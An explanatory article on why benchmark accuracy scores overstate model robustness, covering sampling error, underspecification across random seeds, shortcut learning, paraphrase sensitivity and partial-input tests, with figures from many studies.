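# Why one benchmark accuracy score does not show how robust a model is

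## What does a benchmark accuracy score tell us?

A benchmark is a standardized test for artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers give every model the same questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and usually report a single number, accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. Developers quote accuracy when they release a model, and researchers use it to decide whether a new method beats an old one. An accuracy score can give quite strong support to some claims about a model's future performance, but it gives little support to the claim that a model is robust, meaning that it still behaves correctly when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Many readers nevertheless take a high score to mean that the model will keep answering correctly when people ask similar things in their own way.

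Benchmarking took its present form in the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had funded ambitious AI projects that fell far short of their goals, and it wanted to know whether anything was improving. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency began to set concrete problems, publish the data for building systems, and score every system on data that its builders had not seen. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) describes the method in a few steps. The data is split into a training set and a test set, builders may do anything with the training set, and they compete to have their models rank highest on the test set. The test set is also called the held-out set, because developers keep its questions out of training and compute accuracy on them alone.

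### From questions to a percentage

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to show how a benchmark represents an abstract ability as a number. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems and is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model answers each word problem with a short free response, and the metric is exact match, meaning that the response has to agree with the answer key.

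Each question exists in one wording. The model receives it and produces some text, and a scorer (the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as correct) gives that text a 1 or a 0. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a language model acting as judge, and 13.0% on human ratings. With n questions and scores s₁ to sₙ, accuracy is the mean:

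accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Accuracy counts only whether each answer is correct. A lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model worked out, and a wrong answer scores 0 however confidently the model gave it.

### What the score guarantees

If a benchmark's questions are a random draw from a much larger source, a model's accuracy on them estimates its expected accuracy, the probability that it would correctly answer a new question from that source. In the standard version, called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation, the test examples come independently from the same distribution as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from that distribution. The contract places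 no condition on how the model arrives at its answers, only on its average performance, and many quite different models can satisfy it equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

Developers of a handwritten-digit classifier can draw training and test data from the same distribution by randomly splitting one set of images. A general-purpose language model is trained on all sorts of text, so nobody can draw a test that strictly comes from "the same distribution". Its benchmark score only indicates how accurately it would answer more questions from the same source as the benchmark's.

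Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that must hold for a benchmark score to reliably estimate a model's accuracy even on a single distribution of questions. The evaluation data must be independent of the models, so the models can't have been trained on it. The questions must be independent samples from that distribution, and there must be enough of them for the average to be stable.

Test questions may not be independent of a model's training data, because developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, and 38.2% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams that may appear in that text. Milder breaches of independence seem to matter less. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose models' settings by their scores on the test questions, which textbooks forbid. This raised the scores,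 but often by little compared with other sources of noise, and it hardly changed the ranking of the models. Choosing settings leaks far less about the questions than training on them does, so the finding does not extend to models that saw the answers in training.

Benchmarks often fail to meet the sampling condition. Only 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% took all of their questions from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take it without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Accuracy on AIME therefore does not predict accuracy on similar problems with larger numbers.

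*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Readers usually want to know a model's generalized accuracy, which a finite test can only estimate, because few people need a model to answer the exact questions in the test.

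### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to compute the uncertainty in that estimate. If each answer scores 1 or 0, and the accuracy is p on n independent questions, then the standard error, roughly the typical distance between measured and expected accuracy, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 0.9, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the conventional 95% margin of about 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. The margin is wider on a smaller test. A score of 90% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, would have a margin of about 4.6 points.

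The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The gap between two models' scores also has a margin of error. For example, one model might answer 920 of 1,000 questions correctly and another 900. If they answered separate samples of questions, the margin on the two-point gap is about 2.5 points, so the gap could be chance. If they answered the same questions and tended to miss the same ones (a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, say), the margin falls to about 1.8 points and the lead looks real. The paper on the software library *evalci* (2026) reports that a two-point gap is frequently within the noise even on benchmarks of a few thousand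 questions. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Even a correctly computed margin of error reflects only the choice of questions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the developers of the benchmark-running program lm-eval, explains that the program's default interval estimates how much results would vary if someone drew new questions from the same distribution. The wording and the scorer stay fixed, so the interval does not include their effect on the results.

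*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured that influence by varying both. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt around the questions. Using 100,000 questions would shrink the sampling margin in the example above from 1.9 points to 0.2, but it would not reduce a 1.4-point difference of this kind. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice among three judge models contributed 43.8%. The missing part is therefore small on some benchmarks and dominant on others, and the accuracy score does not show which. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) confirms that more questions do not help with disagreement between judges either. A larger sample can even mislead.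 Messing ran simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

### Three models that each score 900 out of 1,000

Wording and scoring are properties of the test, but high accuracy can also hide failures in the model. The model may rely on a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on the benchmark but is not the ability its designers meant to test. It may show paraphrase sensitivity, which means its answers tend to change when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. It may also have poor calibration, which means the confidence it states does not match how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers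 given with 80% confidence are correct.

Imagine three models that take the same multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions, state a confidence with every answer, and each get 900 right.

The cue-dependent model can answer 600 of the questions from knowledge of the subject. On another 300, it picks the right option because that option is longer and more carefully qualified. A user who types a question into a chat window supplies no options, so the cue disappears. If the model has no other way to answer those 300, its accuracy in use will be closer to 60% than to its benchmark score of 90%.

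The wording-dependent model answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly in the benchmark's wording, but only 700 correctly in every wording that a tester tries. The other 300 each have at least one wording on which the model fails. A user who rephrases a question to check an answer may therefore get a different one, and two colleagues with the same problem may get opposite advice. The score does not show how often this will happen, because that depends on how people phrase their questions.

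The overconfident model gives 99% confidence for every answer, but only 90% of its answers are correct. A user who trusts the 99% figure expects 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers and gets 100. Because the confidence is the same for correct and incorrect answers, it doesn't help the user decide which ones to check. The gap between expected and actual reliability is wider on longer tasks. If a task needs 20 correct answers in a row and errors are independent, 99% accuracy would give an 82% chance of finishing without an error, but at 90% accuracy the chance is 12%.

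These models have the same accuracy, standard error and confidence interval. A new sample from the same source, however large, would not distinguish them, because it would contain the same cues and style of wording, and the scoring would still not account for the models' stated confidence.

The wording-dependent model has a rough counterpart among current systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The paper also estimated how often each model would get all four variants right on four tries each, sixteen answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

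Some of that drop occurs because sixteen answers give more chances to fail than one. The researchers also kept only questions on which some model had already failed, and their variants rename things or alter the layout, which sometimes changes the correct answer. The figures are therefore good evidence of inconsistency on nearly identical tasks, but weaker evidence about sensitivity to paraphrase in the strict sense.

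### Why people keep using a single score

A benchmark accuracy score is useful because every model answers the same questions and is scored the same way, which makes results comparable. It also gives developers a number to improve when they change something in training. Competition over such scores has advanced the field. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes as a revolution in deep learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to protein structure prediction, where models that far outperformed earlier methods on a long-running benchmark won their makers a Nobel Prize in 2024.

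Researchers at Princeton University call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" in a comment to NIST. They put 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and applied twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy still matters, since a model with 500 right answers would probably serve its users worse than any of the three imagined above.

The score also takes little work to produce, because exact match needs only one answer per question and a comparison with the key. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers per question, which meant 3,264 answers for each model instead of 544. In Messing's safety example, using three prompt wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

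## Why can models with equal accuracy behave differently?

To produce a model, developers choose an architecture and a dataset, run a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to fit the data, and check the result on held-out questions. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many equally accurate models. They argue that incidental choices, such as the starting values of the weights, then determine which of those models the developers get.

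Epidemic forecasting provides a simple example. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns: β, the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference, not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 4.5%. A program that fits the model to early data will return one pair or another depending on where its search began.

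### The set of equally good models

Let F be the set of models that a pipeline could return, and let P be the distribution that supplies the training and test data. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on an input X with correct output Y drawn from P:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is one minus the expected accuracy. The set of risk-equivalent models is then

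F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest risk that any model in F attains and ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.01, models within one percentage point of the best count as equal. D'Amour and colleagues leave the tolerance informal. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) makes it explicit for a closely related set, known as the Rashomon set, and notes that the right ε depends on the application.

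A pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many models. This is harmless if they all behave alike wherever people use them, but a held-out test shows only that a model belongs to F* and doesn't distinguish it from the other members. Two models with accuracy a can disagree on up to 2(1 − a) of even the test questions, or 20% if each scores 90%. Their scores don't limit how often they disagree on inputs from other sources.

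For a general-purpose language model, P is the source of the benchmark's questions, and F* is the set of models that would score about equally well on questions from that source.

### A shortcut that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels in photographs. The intended rule uses the animal's shape. A shortcut uses the background, with grass labeled "cow" and sand labeled "camel". Both rules are correct on 99% of the photographs. The other 1%, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach, are conflict cases, where the two rules give different answers.

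| Photographs | Share of the test | Accuracy of the shape rule | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict cases | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The one-point limit also holds for imperfect models. Suppose conflict cases make up a share δ of the test, and a model has accuracy u on cases where the rules agree and c on conflict cases. Its overall accuracy is then (1 − δ)u + δc. If two models have the same u, their overall accuracies differ by δ(c₁ − c₂), which can't exceed δ. For example, with δ = 1% and u = 90%, the shape model (c = 100%) scores 90.1% and the background model (c = 0%) scores 89.1%.

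A careful comparison on enough photographs could detect that gap, but it would look like a trivial difference in quality. The gap also nearly disappears if the shape model is right on 89% of the ordinary photographs instead of 90%, because it then scores 89.11% against the background model's 89.10%. A developer choosing by accuracy would then in effect be choosing at random between a model that gets every conflict case right and one that gets them all wrong. For a user whose photographs are half conflict cases, the shape model would be 94.5% accurate and the background model 45%.

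### Two reasons for relying on a shortcut

In the photograph example, a model that uses the intended rule can score as well as any other, but nothing in the pipeline selects it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this underspecified failure from a structural one, in which the model with the best i.i.d. accuracy has to use the shortcut. If some of the photographs were too blurred to show the animal's shape, for example, the background would be the best remaining evidence, and a model that ignored it would be less accurate on the test.

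One real structural case comes from dermatology. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged to be cancerous, and a classifier came to rely heavily on the marks. The doctors may have known things about the patients that the images don't show, so the marks carried real information. The most accurate model on that data would therefore use the marks, but it would fail on new patients whom no doctor had yet examined.

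The remedy depends on why the model uses the shortcut. In a structural case, where the data makes every accurate model use the shortcut, developers need different data or must accept a lower held-out score to remove it. In an underspecified case, they can in principle add a requirement without lowering the score, because some model in F* already meets it. If developers retrain with the same pipeline, the second model should have the same defect in a structural case, but it may behave quite differently in an underspecified one.

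### Retraining with a different random seed

Researchers can check that prediction by retraining a model with a different random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The seed determines the initial values of some or all of the weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues retrained several pipelines with changes of this sort and confirmed that the resulting copies performed almost equally well on held-out data. They then gave the copies stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one stated requirement on a model's behaviour.

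In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Average held-out accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on the clean images did not reliably correlate with its accuracy on the corrupted ones. Among thirty copies of a larger classifier, all fine-tuned from one pretrained model, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.09 points on clean images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

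Another experiment tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, built from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The time of a blood test can give clues about a patient's condition because staff order extra tests for patients who worry them, but routines differ between hospitals and may change. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network types, and all performed similarly on held-out data. They then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. When two versions differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or moments than those that changed in the other. In a preliminary trial, a version trained without any timestamps matched the original's held-out performance,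 which suggests that reliance on the time of day was underspecified rather than necessary for good performance.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on MNLI. In that task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the questions on average.

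The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which includes cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever the two sentences share their words. On the cases where this shortcut fails, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, while guessing would give 50%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On simple pairs like this, the worst copy was right 0% of the time and the best 66%.

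### Why the spread is the evidence

A low average on a stress test can have causes that affect every copy of a model. Pixelated images contain less information than clean ones, so any model will do worse on them, and a structural problem in the training data would lower every copy's score. Neither can explain why one copy of BERT gets 5% of the conflict cases right and another 55%, since both had the same data, architecture and test. The training pipeline did not determine how a copy would handle those cases. The best copies also show that the pipeline could produce a model that relied less on the shortcut at the same held-out accuracy, although even 66% on a two-way choice is far from mastering the grammar.

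In McCoy and colleagues' results, all 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences ("The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor"). The low average and small spread point to a cause that the copies share, such as the MNLI data or BERT's pretraining. They don't prove that the failure is structural, because new seeds reach only a small part of F*. A different architecture or training method might find a model that handles passives at the same MNLI accuracy.

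Some spread between copies also arises by chance, because any finite test happens to suit some better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated how much by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated figure with unlimited test questions was 0.21, so most of the variation was due to chance. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

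D'Amour and colleagues made similar checks. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those images could not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence from a classifier for skin conditions was weaker. Its copies appeared to vary in accuracy on several skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation.

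One study tested whether held-out accuracy predicts stress-test results, which would let a developer choose a model by its accuracy score. It pretrained a large BERT model five times and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. Across the 100 resulting models, the rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS, the stress test, was 0.07, so choosing the model with the highest MNLI score would have given almost no help in finding the best one on HANS. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results.

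### Do large language models vary as much?

The larger BERT has 340 million parameters (adjustable weights). Current language models are far bigger, and developers can't afford to train them from scratch dozens of times. The evidence for larger models therefore comes from training moderately sized models a few times, or from repeating only a late stage of training.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent between runs of the same size, except for two runs in which training had become unstable. The individual answers matched much less well. Agreement between runs was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models this small guess a lot, which probably explains part of the disagreement.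 Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of larger models grow more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest never do. Rare words and words that carry content converged least.

Results for models with one to three billion parameters are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different random seeds, and substantial differences remained when the data order was fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of benchmarks but differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test.

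Larger size may reduce the role of chance without removing it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The copies fell into two groups. One scored near 0% on MMLU because it didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of a model three times the size scored around or above 25%, but its copies also split into two groups when the training mix contained a smaller share of MMLU questions. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model acquires an ability, but it doesn't show that equal scores conceal the difference, because these copies had unequal accuracy.

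Repeating a late stage of training usually changes the results little. *MLToolBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train a 35-billion-parameter model on machine-learning tasks with three random seeds. With rewards only for the final outcome, success ranged from 46.8% to 48.8% on familiar kinds of task and from 42.0% to 44.0% on unfamiliar ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that the results of three runs of a 32-billion-parameter coding model had a standard deviation of less than half a point, and that the kinds of failure were also stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and found that behaviour varied less than accuracy. Models from all three seeds reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but their accuracy varied enough to overturn five conclusions that the researchers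 had already written down.

Even three seeds would probably reveal a spread as wide as BERT's. The BERT copies' scores on the word-overlap conflict cases had a standard deviation of 12 points, and three random draws from such a distribution would span about 20 points on average. The two-point range in *MLToolBench* is therefore evidence against variation of that size on its tests. However, those tests measure average success on unfamiliar tasks and don't isolate conflict cases. All the runs also began from the same fine-tuned model, so they could reach only a small part of F*.

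The underspecification argument doesn't depend on seeds. D'Amour and colleagues varied the seed because it is the most innocuous change a researcher can make. They conjecture that varying the optimizer, the batch size and other routine settings would reveal a much larger set of similarly accurate models (F*). Models from different companies differ in all of these settings and in their training data. It would be surprising if two of them with the same benchmark score behaved alike everywhere else, even if retraining either one with a new seed changed very little.

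### Why an exam tells us more about a person

Exams also test people on a small sample of questions, and examiners still conclude that those who do well understand the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

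Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or an invalid use of it. They define a keystone set as a minimal set of questions that rules out every incorrect interpretation a person might hold. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore understand the concept. Language models may have interpretations that no person would hold, and one of these could give the correct answer to every keystone question but be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. The problem resembles underspecification, in that correct answers to the keystone questions leave only one possible interpretation for a person but possibly many for a model.

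In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and the same share of those that asked for an edit to an existing one. When they had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, which the study reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

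In a second procedure, models wrote new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly. They were told to answer each new question either correctly or slightly incorrectly, and then to grade the answers. About 31% of the grades contradicted these instructions. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model told to answer correctly can also give a wrong answer and then grade it as correct.

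*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers measured no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because the argument depends on a contrast with people. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which added several correct classifications to the definition, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right, and a model with 90% accuracy on independent questions would do that only 35% of the time. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

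*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes the word "illusion". In people, the abilities to explain a concept, apply it and spot errors in its use tend to go together, though imperfectly. The paper suggests that these abilities are less closely connected in language models, so a model that defines a rhyme scheme and then breaks it may have part of the understanding and fail to use it. Behaviour alone can't show whether the relevant mechanism is missing or inactive. Either way, a correct definition is weaker evidence that a model can apply a concept than it would be for a person, so a benchmark made of exam questions has to test application separately.

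## How do shortcuts raise a score?

A shortcut raises a benchmark score when the cue it relies on appears in the held-out questions as well as in the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures caused by shortcuts under the name "shortcut learning" and gave a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the position of each shape instead of its appearance.

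Such cues usually come from the way people collect data. Cows graze on grass, so most photographs of cows show grass. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize each hospital's scans, partly from a metal token visible in them, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. More data does not help if people collect it in the same way, because the larger dataset contains the same associations.

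Training then favours cues that are easy to use. A classifier only has to separate the categories in its data, so it does not need to learn every feature that defines a cat. Standard image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Which cues are easy depends partly on the model's design. The star-and-moon network had separate weights for every pixel, which made position easy to learn. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it could not have learned that shortcut.

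An ordinary held-out set does not correct this, because it comes from the same data and its stars and moons sit in the same corners as in training. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all score highly. A model that uses a shortcut therefore gets points on every question where the cue is present, including those it could not have answered in the intended way.

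### How little a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how strongly training discourages one kind of shortcut, in which a model answers questions about images without using the images. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the correct answer. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The best model that uses the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has both the question and the image. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). The difference between them is

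H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds for someone who already has the question.

Suppose the image always settles the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a fracture?" If half of the answers are yes, the image provides an average of 1 bit of information about the answer. This falls to 0.47 bits if 90% are yes, and to 0.08 bits if 99% are yes. In the 99% case, a model could ignore every image and always give "yes" a 99% probability. Its average loss would be within 0.08 bits of the lowest possible, and it would score 99% on held-out questions. More training data from the same source would not widen this gap in loss.

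Even a small gap favours the model that uses the image, but Ahmed and colleagues suggest why training may not produce such a model. Developers usually build these models on top of a language model already trained on a lot of text. The text side starts near its best, which leaves the image side little error to learn from. The training data also never include a missing or mismatched image, so the loss does not constrain how the model handles one.

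### Cues that annotators leave behind

Researchers first studied language shortcuts closely in sentence-pair datasets like MNLI. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, and they fell into habits. For example, the quickest way to write a contradiction is to add a word like "not" or "nobody", so the second sentence alone gives a hint about the label. Such traces of how people produced the data are called annotation artefacts.

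A hypothesis-only baseline exposes these shortcuts. This classifier is given only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis, so it cannot judge how the two sentences relate. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that such classifiers scored well above a rule that always gives the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues then used one to divide test sets into easy and hard questions.

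The baseline shows that a cue exists, and HANS tested whether models follow one. Its sentence pairs were built from templates so that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. In half of the pairs the first sentence implies the second, so a model that looks only for shared words gets them right. In the other half, the conflict cases, it does not. In some of these the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first ("The doctor near the lawyer slept" does not imply "The lawyer slept"), and in others it is a complete clause of the first ("If the judge sang, the doctor left" does not imply "The judge sang").

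The worst of the hundred copies of BERT described earlier got only 5% of the word-overlap conflict cases right. A model that was guessing would get about half of them right. A score near 5% is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near 50%, because a model has to follow the wrong rule consistently to do that badly.

### Irrelevant details in arithmetic problems

Grade-school word problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so a model could do well on GSM8K partly by following a rule that turns every number into an operation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes problems where this rule gives the wrong answer, made by adding a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but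 OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Every model the researchers tested did worse on this set, which they named GSM-NoOp, and the score of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell by over 65%. Giving the stronger models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and without the extra clause, barely improved their performance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

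The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an extra clause might still distract a model that can plan a solution. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) traces the failures in Llama-3.3-70B to the layers that determine which operations to perform and to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Amplifying the heads that worked against the wrong plan, by a single factor and without retraining, corrected 51% of the failures. In those cases, the model could evidently form the right plan, but the extra clause had interfered.

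Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, so evidence on newer models comes from rebuilt or similar tests, and it is mixed. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when researchers added two irrelevant details to Bangla school problems, though the set had only 60 problems. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla problems, models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points, while one small standard model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%.

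The strongest models did much better on logic puzzles. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to each puzzle. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 98.1% to 96.4% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 fell from 68.1% to 54.7%. Working through a problem before answering seems to remove most of the effect, at least for formal rules. A remark about small kiwis may be harder to ignore, since it looks like a step in the calculation.

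### Testing with part of the question missing

Unlike conflict cases, a partial-input test does not require the tester to guess the shortcut in advance. The tester removes a part of the input that the question depends on, such as the image, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model still gets many answers right, the remaining text must contain clues to them.

The result means little without a baseline, and chance is often too low a baseline. In a 3D-reasoning benchmark from October 2026, researchers asked models about objects made of coloured blocks, first with images and then without them. Without the images, three models answered "0" to every question in one task and "3" to every question in another, scoring 51% and 43% respectively. The researchers also wrote a five-option version of another task in which the correct option was always the middle one. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 100%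 on it without images by always choosing the middle option. A tester should therefore also compute the highest score a model could get by giving the same answer to every question.

A model's score without images also depends on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. When they left the image out without saying so, the model usually answered as though it had seen one. When they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower in most categories. A test that uses only the second prompt can therefore underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers.

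Prompting an existing model shows what it can already answer from partial input, but researchers have to train a model to find out what it could learn to answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They tested it on items it had not trained on.

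| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro adds wrong options to MMLU to make guessing harder, but a language model wrote them, and they seem to be easier to tell from the correct ones. A repaired benchmark can still contain shortcuts. TruthfulQA cut its options from four to two after other researchers showed that the odd one out was often correct, but the classifier scored 83% on the new version.

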